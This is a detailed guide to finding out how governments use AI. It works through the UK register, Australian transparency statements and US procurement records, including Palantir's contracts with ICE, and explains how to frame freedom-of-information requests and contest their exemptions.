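The register held 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the mandate. It held about 120 by January 2026 and 125 by March. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government's reply to MPs in May 2026, put the number at over 130. *Document type*, an undated page on the government's website, GOV.UK, lists 155 records in the site's search index. This is presumably the latest figure, since it is so far above May's. It includes voluntary records from councils and any for retired tools, so the number of central government tools in use is lower.

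Official figures for the register can be out of date. In November 2025 a minister told Parliament that bodies had published "over 36" records (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*), although GDS had counted 59 six months earlier. The blog post that gave the count of 59 also mentioned 26 recent records from central government and 10 from devolved and local government, a total of 36. The minister's figure may have come from there, in which case it covered only a few months' additions. It is safer to count the records directly.

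Searching the UK's algorithmic transparency register by keyword is safer than relying on its filters. The search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lists 37 organizations. The list omits the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, even though the office had filed two records by March 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026).

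#### The Public Accounts Committee's criticism

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, has pressed DSIT about the register in two reports. In the first, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), it cited the 33 records as a sign that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. It asked DSIT to report within six months on how well departments were complying.

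The second report, in March 2026, was about using data to catch fraud and error, which cost taxpayers an estimated £55 billion to £81 billion in 2023–24. Only 11 records mentioned fraud. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) quoted the committee's finding that DSIT "knows that not all the expected cases have been recorded".

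At the committee's hearing on 15 January, Mian admitted that the register "is not a complete list" but was "pretty confident" that it held the majority of the records due. If 120 records were more than half, fewer than 240 were due. That upper limit is rough and covers only the tools that departments had recognized as meeting the test.

Mian and Mark Cheeseman, who heads the Public Sector Fraud Authority, defended some of the gaps. Cheeseman argued that a full account of the checks would give fraudsters "a guidebook" to getting around them. This is a good reason to leave out details such as which data a fraud check compares, as the exemptions already allow, but a much weaker reason for having no record. Cheeseman accepted that public bodies should talk about the analytics they use, and the authority itself has published a record for a tool that speeds up fraud risk assessments.

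The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said at the hearing that the Department for Work and Pensions had withdrawn two fraud-detection systems because it was worried about the ATRS. Cheeseman could not comment on that case. If the chair was right, the duty to publish can change which systems a department runs, and a count of published records would not show that effect.

#### A milestone with three conditions

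DSIT's main evidence of progress is that, at the end of 2025, it met a target to publish records for all in-scope tools that departments had identified as of March 2025, excluding those of arm's-length bodies. Each of these conditions made the target easier to meet. Tools that departments had not recognized did not count, nor did tools they adopted after March 2025. Excluding arm's-length bodies left out services that handle much of the government's contact with the public, including prisons, land registration and driving tests.

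GDS nevertheless wrote in *Working in the open* that the milestone "gives us a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. Mian's evidence a few weeks later contradicted this. In May 2026 the government marked the committee's recommendation that all bodies should comply as "implemented", but the next paragraph of its response described compliance as "an ongoing effort", so the label is best read as meaning that a process exists.

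DSIT asks departments twice a year to map their new in-scope tools. The returns are worth requesting from DSIT or the department concerned because they should name tools that still have no record.

Later correspondence has added little in public about the register. A letter from Mian on 18 May dealt with delays to several recommendations from the 2025 report, but the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) does not include the one on the register. The next letter, Mian (2026) of 14 July, could be mistaken for an update, but it concerns recommendation 3 of the same report, on digital skills, and the register is recommendation 2.

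In a separate exchange about the fraud report, the committee's chair wrote to the departments on 17 June about their reply (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretaries at HM Treasury*, 2026). The departments answered on 4 August, and the committee published their answer on 3 September (Public Accounts Committee, *Joint letter from the Permanent Secretary at HM Treasury*, 2026). Readers can check these two letters to see whether MPs accepted that the recommendation on the register had been implemented.

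Despite its gaps, the British form may give a searcher more information about a system than a US entry does. It has a section on the underlying model, including the purpose of each dataset. GDS revised the form in May 2025 to suit large language models and off-the-shelf tools. Estonia has translated and piloted it, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

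### Australia's statements

Since February 2025, Australian government policy has required federal agencies to publish an AI transparency statement and review it at least once a year. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) sets the standard for these statements, which has eight elements, including the agency's reasons for using AI, the types of use, whether the public deals with the AI directly, how the agency monitors it and whom to contact. Agencies do not have to list their AI systems.

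The main test of compliance came from researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society in Australia. They first searched the internet for statements as a member of the public might, then worked through lists of agencies from the DTA and the information commissioner. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they found no statement for 30 bodies that might be covered by the policy. The DTA considers some of those bodies out of scope, so the search can show at most 30 breaches. The researchers asked for an explicit list of the bodies bound by the policy, because nobody can calculate a compliance rate without one.

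Even the statements the researchers found were often hard to reach, and few had the clear, direct link that the DTA recommends. Some agencies that used AI left out required points. The researchers worried that an agency could comply formally while telling readers almost nothing. They recommended putting all the statements in one place, tightening the standard and considering what should happen to agencies that ignore it.

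The Australian Digital Health Agency's statement shows why that worry is reasonable. It covers all eight elements, according to *Australian Digital Health Agency*, a page on APS AI Tracker, which saves successive versions of the statements. The agency says it uses AI for analytics, scientific work, and compliance and fraud detection, among other things, but the only tool it names is Microsoft 365 Copilot. The statement doesn't identify which system helps detect fraud or who sold it.

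The British register, however, leaves out Copilot when officials use it for their own office work. A larger agency's statement can be even more informative. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs* shows that Australia's immigration department named Copilot and SmartGate, its automated border gates, in a rewritten statement dated March 2026. The department also disclosed predictive models for cargo and security, without naming them.

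The statements are also reliable only if agencies keep them up to date. Until October 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy and freedom of information, stated that it used no AI for any of its functions. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* records that on 23 October the office replaced this with a list of uses that included giving advice to the public and managing cases. The new text still had "XXXXX" where the date of the last update should be. The two versions don't show whether the office had adopted all these tools recently or had been using some of them while stating that it used none.

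The tracker uses AI models to summarize changes, so it is best to check the summaries against the saved text before relying on them.

The October rewrite also mentions an "AI Use Case Register" inside the office. According to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*, the corporate regulator also has a register, with a named owner for each use, and reports high-risk uses to the DTA. It made these changes after the government updated its AI policy in December 2025. Some Australian agencies therefore now hold something close to a US inventory but do not publish it, and anyone filing a records request can ask for the register by name.

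### Registers backed by law, and one that began with volunteers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires public authorities to register their use of an AI system in an EU database before using it for a purpose the Act treats as high-risk, such as deciding on welfare benefits or sorting job applicants. The public will be able to read most of the entries. Those on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the European Commission and national authorities can read, so outsiders will not see many of the uses they most want to find. The Act does not apply to military and national security uses. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

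These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for this group of uses. A searcher should check the dates in the amended text of Article 113 before drawing conclusions from an empty database.

Canada has two sources that can be checked against each other. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system to make or support administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a risk level, and the department must publish the result. In November 2025 the government also released its first register of AI systems across federal institutions, with about 400 entries. If a system in the register seems to support decisions about individuals but has no published assessment,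 the department should be able to explain why.

The Netherlands opened its algorithm register in December 2022 without a legal duty to file. Ministries and municipalities list algorithms in it, including ones that only follow fixed rules, which the US inventory leaves out. An entry is good evidence that a public body has the algorithm, but where filing is voluntary, a missing entry is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

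Some American states and cities have written their own definitions of the systems agencies must report. New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that materially affect the public. California's 2023 law is narrower and covers "high-risk" systems, which assist or replace officials' discretionary decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. An agency that sees its software as only providing background information for a human decision could conclude that it has nothing to report.

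The table compares the United States, the UK and Australia, where outsiders have checked how well agencies comply. The totals don't rank the governments by how much AI they use, since most of the US entries would not need a record in the UK. Those entries are plans, research or internal office tools, or they have too little influence on decisions about the public.

| | US federal inventory | UK register | Australian statements |
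|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nearly all AI uses, including planned ones | Tools in pilot or use that influence decisions about the public or deal with it directly | An agency's general approach to AI |
| Unit counted | Use case | Tool | Agency |
| Who or what is exempt | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, national security systems, most research | Police, councils, arm's-length bodies that do not deal with the public, bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act | Bodies that the DTA considers out of scope |
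| Penalty for silence | Criticism from auditors and Congress; SBA published nothing until March 2026 | A team must promise a record before it gets money for a new tool | Researchers have asked the DTA to consider one |
| Number of entries | 3,611 for 2025, of which 1,040 are marked as deployed | 155 | No official total; researchers found no statement for 30 bodies that may be in scope |

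## Contracts, privacy assessments and security approvals

An agency that acquires software has to pay for it, protect any personal data in it and approve it for the agency's network. Each step creates records, whether or not anyone involved thinks of the software as AI. These records also cover agencies that the lists leave out, such as the US Defense Department, which reports most of its contracts.

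The table ranks the sources by how much they usually give a searcher.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Award databases | Vendor, buying office, dates, money | Short descriptions that seldom mention AI |
| Solicitations and statements of work | What the system must do, and for how many people | The purchase may never happen |
| Justifications for buying without competition | Product names and systems already in place | They exist only when an agency limits competition |
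| Budget documents | Which program pays | They seldom name a product |
| Privacy assessments | Whose data the system uses | They can be older than the AI feature |
| Security approvals | The platform a tool runs on | One approval can cover many tools |
| Job advertisements | Systems an agency builds itself | They show plans, not results |

### One search, from a company's name to an inventory entry

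Palantir's work for ICE is unusually well documented. A search can start at USAspending, the public database of federal awards, with Palantir as the recipient and ICE as the agency. One result is order 70CTD022FR0000170, from September 2022. In the order number, 70CTD0 stands for ICE's information technology division, 22 is the fiscal year, and F marks an order under an existing contract.

Voidly (2026), a site that republishes USAspending records, lists an ICE order described as "Investigative case management (ICM) operations and maintenance (O&M) support services and custom enhancements". A keyword search for AI would miss this order, to which ICE had committed $150.7 million by April 2026.

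The next step is to check how the order has changed. HigherGov, a commercial contract tracker, shows that the order's potential value rose 66%, from $95.9 million to $159.4 million. That increase suggests that the agency added something, and the modifications show what it was. On April 11, 2025, ICE signed modification P00006 to get a prototype of ImmigrationOS. The notice, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), is on SAM.gov, where agencies announce purchases. ICE wanted the system to help select people for arrest, track those who leave the country on their own and manage deportations from start to finish. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025) put the price at $30 million.

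ICE added another $29.9 million that September for ImmigrationOS licenses and maintenance, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support*. The two modifications would account for about $60 million of the $63.5 million increase. A search limited to new awards in 2025 would have missed both.

Searching by exact number can fail too. In OrangeSlices' copy of the September notice, the order number is missing a zero, and the underlying contract's number has hyphens that the April notice leaves out. Searching for the project's name as well is safer.

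The search can then widen in several directions:

- **The parent contract.** In February 2026 DHS signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion, according to FPDS (2026), the Federal Procurement Data System. It rests on contract 47QTCA24D004L. The same number appears on *Limited Source Justification* (2024), a notice about an earlier order for Palantir's Gotham software.
- **Other agencies.** Fortune (2025) reported on a new Palantir contract with US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles green cards.
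- **Resellers.** The database lists the company that the government pays, which may be a reseller such as Carahsoft. Searching the descriptions for product names can find orders under any seller.
- **Suppliers of data.** 404 Media's *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* used another company's paperwork to show what data ICE wanted to put into a Palantir system.

A project can also move to a new order under a new name. On April 30, 2026, ICE placed an $86.3 million order under the DHS-wide agreement, according to Voidly (2026). Its description refers to an "enforcement case management system" and mentions neither ICM nor ImmigrationOS. The old order was then due to end on May 4, so anyone watching only that order might have concluded that ICE was winding the work down.

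The last step is to match the contracts to the AI inventory. According to FedScoop, Palantir first appeared in the DHS inventory in January 2026. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that the company had run ICM since 2014.

DHS's entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* covers ELITE, the address tool that DHS released from the high-impact safeguards. ELITE has the same vendor and users as ImmigrationOS, and the timing fits, since ELITE became operational on June 7, 2025, eight weeks after the first ImmigrationOS modification. But the entry gives no contract number, so the match is circumstantial. 404 Media's *'ELITE'* strengthened the case for a match with procurement records, internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony.

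*Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, Particle.news' summary of that reporting, ties ELITE to a $29.9 million agreement, the same amount as the September modification. ICE signed that modification on September 25, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support*. ELITE had already been operational for more than three months, so ICE could have used the money to run or extend it, but not to create it.

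The match is weaker for DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a tool that summarizes tips from the public with a large language model. Feng and Stanley identify Palantir as the vendor, but the April notice doesn't describe any similar tool. A searcher would have to ask ICE which contract paid for it.

### What the other documents add

Solicitations show what an agency wants before it buys. Senator Kaine's office posted a letter from early 2026 that lists DHS surveillance tools and cites SAM.gov notices. The list includes both ICE's signed contract with Palantir and a notice of intent to buy iris-scanning licenses. The notice is weaker evidence that a system is in use. It can also take a long time to get from a notice to a working system. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), senior Veterans Affairs officials said a standard contract can take two years to award.

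A statement of work may include details that an award database lacks. The privacy group EPIC obtained ICE's 2014 contract with Palantir through a records request. The file, EPIC (2019), shows that ICE bought a perpetual license for 10,000 users.

When an agency limits competition for a contract, it usually has to explain why, and the explanation often reveals which systems it already runs. ICE argued that only Palantir could deliver ImmigrationOS in time because Palantir's software was already processing data from several ICE and DHS sources, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. These explanations can be hard to find. ICE's April notice became inactive after 30 days, so a search has to include inactive notices. DHS posted the justification for its $1 billion Palantir agreement on May 14, 2026, three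 months after signing, according to Govly's *DHS Blanket Purchase Agreement for Palantir Investigative Case Management System* (2026).

Filtering the award data for purchases without competition doesn't work well either. FPDS marks the DHS agreement as "full and open competition" although Palantir made the only offer. It does so because DHS bought through a schedule, a General Services Administration (GSA) catalog of approved vendors, and such purchases generally count as competitive.

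Budget records can suggest who uses a system. HigherGov breaks down about $38 million of the spending on the ICM order by account. Roughly 13% of that came from the program for foreign students and exchange visitors. This fits Feng and Stanley's finding that ICM draws on the database that monitors those students, though ICE may only have been splitting the cost among accounts.

Privacy assessments are better evidence of what a system does with people's data. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to write one before they build or buy technology that handles identifiable information about the public, and to publish it where practicable. According to the DHS assessment of ICM, users can "perform investigative research", which goes beyond the "case management" in the award description.

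A privacy assessment covers a whole system, so it may not mention an AI feature that the agency added later. The law does not require an assessment for a system that holds information only about government staff, so an internal chatbot may not have one. The UK requires a similar assessment for high-risk uses of personal data but does not require public bodies to publish it.

Security approvals mainly help identify the platform a tool runs on. OMB tells agencies to obtain an authorization to operate before they deploy an AI system. FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses cloud services, publishes a list of approved products and the agencies that have authorized them. The DHS inventory lists the approved system for ELITE as "Palantir Federal Cloud Service". The approval therefore covers a platform on which ICE can run several tools, and a new tool may need no approval of its own. ICE cited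 Palantir's existing approval as a reason not to open ImmigrationOS to competition.

Job advertisements are the weakest source, but they can point to systems that an agency builds itself. Brookings found more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which just over 1,600 mentioned AI. Some recent listings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption mentioned neither AI nor technology, so a keyword search would miss them.

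Other countries have similar records. In the UK, Find a Tender carries notices for purchases begun since February 2025, and Contracts Finder has most of the older ones. Tenders Electronic Daily publishes larger tenders from across the EU. Notices sometimes identify the model. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites research by Cheung and Lau, who compiled Chinese military procurement records that specify tools based on DeepSeek.

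*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) found, through interviews with city employees, that some US cities require a council vote for every purchase. Council agendas in those cities are worth searching.

### Why contract records undercount AI

Purchase classification codes do little to identify AI. ICE coded its 2014 Palantir purchase as "IT strategy and architecture" and left the product code blank on the April 2025 ImmigrationOS notice. DHS coded its $1 billion Palantir agreement in 2026 as business software delivered as a service. Descriptions are no more reliable. FPDS limits them to 250 characters, and the one for the 2026 agreement lists only Palantir software licenses, maintenance and implementation.

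In other cases the agency never buys the AI separately. It can turn on a model inside a cloud account it already pays for, and the records will show only a payment to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A vendor can also add an AI feature to software the agency already licenses. GSA officials told GAO that the vendor of their building-maintenance software had offered a chatbot as an extra that GSA had not requested. The same problem arises when a contractor's product contains another company's model. Brookings, citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude through a Palantir contract.

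Some deals fall outside the ordinary contracting rules, and a searcher who checks only tender sites could miss them. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies under a separate legal authority. GAO has found that such agreements risk being less transparent than standard contracts. The Air Force supported development of its chatbot, NIPRGPT, through an agreement with the nonprofit Wright Brothers Institute. In Britain, officials call their partnerships with AI companies "collaborations", not "procurement", according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*.

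Agencies also build systems themselves. Brookings found that in-house teams alone developed 28% of the deployed uses for which agencies reported who developed them. Their work may show up in payroll and cloud bills but not in a contract for an AI product.

#### A count based on keywords

In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched a commercial database of federal contracts for every new contract with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description. They found 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to them, and their potential value was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion of that potential value.

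The study gives no error rate, but the Palantir search offers a rough test. DHS signed its $1 billion agreement within the study's period, and the description contains neither search term. Including it would have nearly doubled the potential value of the study's civilian contracts, which was about $1.1 billion. Whether it should count is debatable, because it also covers ordinary software. Counting every such agreement would overstate spending on AI, while a keyword search misses most of them.

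Denford and colleagues found AI contracts at 28 agencies, including the Defense Department, while 41 agencies listed individual AI use cases in their 2025 inventories. If both sources count agencies in the same way, at least 14 agencies reported using AI but had no contract that the search found. Some of them may have built their own tools or bought them earlier.

The study also gives inconsistent counts, with a total of 489 contracts for its 2024 edition but 657 for the Defense Department alone. One number may be cumulative and the other not, so the growth in the number of defense contracts is uncertain.

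Keyword searches can also produce false matches. A contract to teach staff about AI would match, although it buys no AI system. Searching for "AI" as a whole word avoids matches on words like "maintenance", which contain the same letters.

Estimates that use other methods differ widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put US public spending on AI at about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024. Denford and colleagues' three editions add up to about $8.1 billion in committed funds from October 2016 to March 2026. The two totals are not directly comparable because Stanford's includes grants and covers different years.

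### Claude for a dollar

In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a program that negotiates software deals for the whole government. In August it announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's agreement let each agency use Claude for up to a year for $1, the same price OpenAI charged. Anthropic's offer also covered Congress and the courts, which do not file AI inventories with OMB.

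At that price, spending is a very poor measure of use. An agency with 50,000 people on Claude would have paid the same dollar as one that signed up and never logged in. The purchase might not appear on USAspending, because agencies generally don't have to report purchases below the micro-purchase threshold, then $10,000. If an agency moved to normal prices after the year ended, its spending would rise sharply even if its use of Claude didn't increase.

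High prices can be just as misleading as low ones. GAO reported that companies had proposed AI licenses for the Army's new infantry combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year. The Army rejected the proposal, but if it had accepted, that one use would have appeared far larger in the spending data than every $1 chatbot agreement.

License counts are a better guide, and the Energy Department publishes its own estimates. Bills based on usage would be better still. GSA told GAO that it was pursuing usage-based pricing for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models, because it did not expect most employees to use the platform heavily. But an agency could still use a frontier model through USAi without its own contract with the model's maker.

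The contract date doesn't show which model an agency is using. GSA's agreement gives agencies Anthropic's models "with continuous updates", so an agency that signed in August 2025 could be using a much newer version a few months later.

### Bought, but not necessarily running

In the cities covered by *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, officials had to sign a contract before they could access a vendor's paid AI system. Contracts for purchased software therefore often come before use, but use does not always follow. For example, DHS had committed $0 to its $1 billion agreement on the day it signed. The $1 billion was only a ceiling on future orders.

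GAO's review, published in April 2026, is the closest official look at what happens between signing an AI contract and using the system. Auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four each at the Defense Department and DHS, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. They examined 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. They chose a varied sample, so the results can't be generalized to the rest of government.

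GAO chose its civilian cases by starting with AI inventories and news stories, then asking officials whether each use had a contract. Agency leaders told GAO about one recent use that was missing from the public inventory. For the Defense Department, GAO worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Outsiders often have to start with contracts and look for the uses, without help from officials.

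The review found mainly management problems. Agencies struggled to find technical experts, secure rights to data, write clear requirements, test systems and predict costs, and ordinary contracting was too slow for AI. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. GAO recommended that each start doing so, and all four agreed.

Agencies later dropped three of the 13 systems. Veterans Affairs paid for software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, but retired it in January 2023, before it entered production. The department wrote down no lessons from it, so a searcher can learn more from the contract about how the system began than about how it ended. In February 2026, DHS reported that two AI tools at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) were no longer in use, one for assessing damage from aerial images and one for drafting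 disaster plans.

The wording of a notice can affect whether a system appears to be in use. ICE's notice for its September 2025 modification described ImmigrationOS as "currently being deployed", while ExecutiveGov's report on the notice called it "currently used". A system could be "currently being deployed" when few officers had opened it. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* concluded that procurement records are likely to show which models agencies have licensed, but are less informative about which bodies routinely use them.

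Money committed under a contract is stronger evidence of use than the contract's ceiling. A renewal is usually stronger evidence than a first order, since an agency has less reason to keep paying for a tool it has abandoned. But renewals can mislead. GAO found that FEMA had recently decided to keep using its damage-assessment vendor for another 12 months, yet DHS reported the tool as retired in February 2026.

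## Public records requests

Inventories and contract databases contain what agencies were required to publish or chose to publish. A public records request can turn up the underlying documents, such as an impact assessment, a vendor's manual or staff chats with a chatbot. It also works for agencies that file no inventory. 404 Media has based stories on FOIA requests, including one about a chatbot the Air Force bought to let intelligence analysts ask questions about surveillance imagery.

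### How to make a request

Anyone can use FOIA without giving a reason, and each US state has its own law for state and local bodies. No central office searches the whole federal government, so the requester has to do some of the agency's thinking:

1. Pick the office that holds the record. ICE and DHS headquarters handle requests separately, and an agency's contracting office, privacy office and chief AI officer keep different documents about the same system.
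2. Name the system or the type of document. Inventories and contracts supply the names. It helps to give the vendor, any older name and the inventory ID too.
3. Give a start date and an end date.
4. Ask for a list first and the files second. FOIA doesn't oblige an agency to write a new list, so the request should be for one that probably exists, such as a log of security approvals or a vendor's license report.
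5. Appeal within the agency if it refuses or if its search was too narrow. Requesters have at least 90 days. The Office of Government Information Services, part of the National Archives, mediates for free.
6. Sue in federal court if the appeal fails. A requester can usually skip the appeal if the agency misses its deadline, which is normally 20 working days.

A contract number alone is a poor search term in a records request. In *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory*, Shah (2025) reported that some contract numbers were missing and others matched no purchase order. Shah, who runs the legal group Just Futures Law, also found that DHS had listed some tools as "retired" because it had decided they were not AI. Those tools may still be running, so a requester can ask for the record of that decision.

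"AI" can also be a poor search term. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* calls the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout, so a search of officials' email for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" could miss a document like it.

### A request that fails and one that works

FOIA requires requesters to describe the records they want reasonably well. A request for "all records about AI" would cover every newsletter and meeting invitation in every office that mentions AI, and the agency can reject it as too vague or put it in its slow queue. British departments can also refuse requests that would cost too much to answer. One request, published as *Records of interactions with ChatGPT*, was for the chatbot logs of all UK ministers, plus policies, emails and briefings about their use of chatbots. The department replied that just finding out whether it held the information would exceed the legal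 cost limit.

A request for the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, shows how much the wording can matter. In January 2025 a requester asked for the full history as the export file that OpenAI provides. DSIT refused in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) because the file mixed personal chats with official ones, and separating them would have cost more than £600, the equivalent of 24 hours' work. But it suggested a request it could answer, for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses that Kyle had made as Secretary of State.

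The requester filed a new request the same day, February 11. It was narrower but covered everything the requester was entitled to see. DSIT released the chats four weeks later in *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025).

In the US, for example, a requester could ask about ICE's license plate reader. DHS relabeled it as a pilot, so it needs a certification to stay exempt from the high-impact safeguards. The department's chief AI officer issues these certifications, so the request should go to DHS headquarters. It would name the tool, License Plate Capture and Analysis, and cover September 2025 to July 2026. It would ask first for the department's tracking list of certified pilots, then for this tool's certification and any impact assessment. It would also offer to pay up to a stated sum and to narrow the request by phone. If DHS replied that it had no certification, the requester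 would know that the exemption lacked its required paperwork.

Requesters who draft with a chatbot should shorten the text before sending it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which handles complaints about records requests in the UK, warns in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that AI-written requests tend to be long, ask for more than the requester wants and cite cases that don't exist.

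### The exemptions that block AI records

FOIA has nine exemptions, and four of them matter most for AI.

FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside. Agencies use it to withhold prices, technical manuals and vendors' test results. For decades, courts generally asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information is now confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too.

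Requesters can contest an Exemption 4 claim on several grounds. The exemption doesn't cover material the agency produced itself, such as accuracy tests and user counts, except for passages that repeat the vendor's secrets. It also doesn't cover facts that the vendor has advertised or another agency has released. Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from release. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that under Exemption 4 this means harm to the company's commercial interests. In that court's territory, at least, the agency has to explain what the harm would be, which restores part of what requesters lost in 2019. State law can be less helpful. Bunnell (2021) argues that trade-secret protection and weak state records laws can together shield even badly flawed algorithms from scrutiny.

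Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, including draft impact assessments and staff advice on whether to adopt a tool. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a draft can stay secret even if the agency said nothing further on the matter. Requesters do better to ask for the signed decision and any documents it adopts, and for facts separately from advice. An agency would struggle to call its summaries of high-impact determinations and waivers deliberative, since OMB requires it to publish them. The exemption also doesn't cover emails with a company that is trying to sell the agency something, because it protects communications within and between agencies.

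Exemption 7(E) protects law enforcement techniques if disclosure would risk helping people evade the law. Courts often accept fairly thin explanations of that risk. A requester can answer that the public already knows the technique, ideally by attaching the agency's own inventory entry. The requester can also ask for records that would not help an offender, such as costs, numbers of users, error rates and audit reports. A Dutch ministry made a similar argument when it refused to release the indicators in a welfare-fraud model, saying lawbreakers would learn which data to concentrate on, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*.

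Exemption 1, for properly classified information, is the hardest to overcome, and judges usually defer to the agency. A requester can ask for the unclassified parts or file a separate request for declassification review. The agency may also refuse to say whether any records exist, which US lawyers call a Glomar response. The main way to challenge that refusal is to show that the government has already officially acknowledged the same fact. Leaks and press reports don't count as official acknowledgment.

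#### When an agency takes back its confirmation

A British case tested a similar refusal of a request about language models. Thomas Elsbury, a tax adviser, suspected that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) was using a chatbot to reject companies' claims for research tax relief, because some of its letters had American spellings, many em dashes and reasoning that didn't match the facts. In December 2023 he asked HMRC how the team handling these claims used language models.

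HMRC confirmed that it held the information but withheld it, saying that release would harm tax collection. Eight months later it changed its answer to "neither confirm nor deny", and the Information Commissioner accepted this. In August 2025 the First-tier Tribunal overturned the Commissioner's decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) explains that HMRC could not take back its confirmation and had no evidence that admitting to the use of language models would help fraudsters.

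Elsbury won nearly 20 months after the request, but HMRC only had to say whether it held each item and could still refuse to release it on other grounds. *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) gives HMRC's deadline as September 18, 2025. The letters gave reason to ask whether HMRC had used a chatbot, but they don't prove that it did, since people also write with em dashes.

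### Records that only the vendor has

An exemption matters only if the agency has the record. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. A vendor's training data, source code and internal tests may not qualify if the agency never received them. Similarly, if a supplier never told the agency whose model its product runs on, the agency can truthfully reply that it has no records identifying the model.

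FOIA covers records that a contractor keeps for an agency for records management. This may help requesters get chat logs stored on a vendor's servers, depending on the contract terms. British law also covers information that someone else holds on a public body's behalf.

A practical approach is to get the contract first, see what the vendor had to deliver, and name those items in a second request. They might include an acceptance test, a security plan or a list of subcontractors that process data. The subcontractor list is a promising place to find the name of a model supplier. Another agency that uses the same product may have a manual that the first one lacks. The longer-term remedy is to change how governments buy these systems. *Transparency's AI Problem* proposes that governments make data sharing a condition of their contracts.

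### What happened when researchers sent many requests

Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman carried out the classic test of records requests for algorithms in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They filed 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive programs, some used in policing, bail and child welfare. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the rules its model used and a substantial account of how its developers had built it. Trade-secret claims were part of the problem, but many governments had few records to release, however well a request was worded, because nobody had written them or the contractor had never handed them over.

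Requests are better at showing whether a system exists. Researchers at Georgetown Law sent 106 of them to state and local police for their 2016 study of face recognition. They chose agencies that had apparently tried the technology, plus the 50 largest forces. According to The Perpetual Line-Up's *Methodology*, they asked for policies, audits, training materials, contracts and agreements with other agencies. They received substantive responses from 90 agencies and more than 15,000 pages. The published list sorts 105 agencies by their answers:

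| Answer | Agencies |
|---|---:|
| Used or had acquired face recognition | 43 |
| Had used or acquired it in the past | 8 |
| Planned to use it | 1 |
| No records; said it did not use it | 24 |
| No records; did not say whether it used it | 13 |
| Refused completely | 1 |
| No reply | 15 |

The records indicated whether 76 agencies used face recognition, while the status of 29 others remained unknown. These figures can't be used to estimate how common face recognition was among police, because the researchers deliberately included agencies known to use it. The records and dozens of interviews supported the main finding of Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016) that more than half of American adults were in a face recognition network that police could search.

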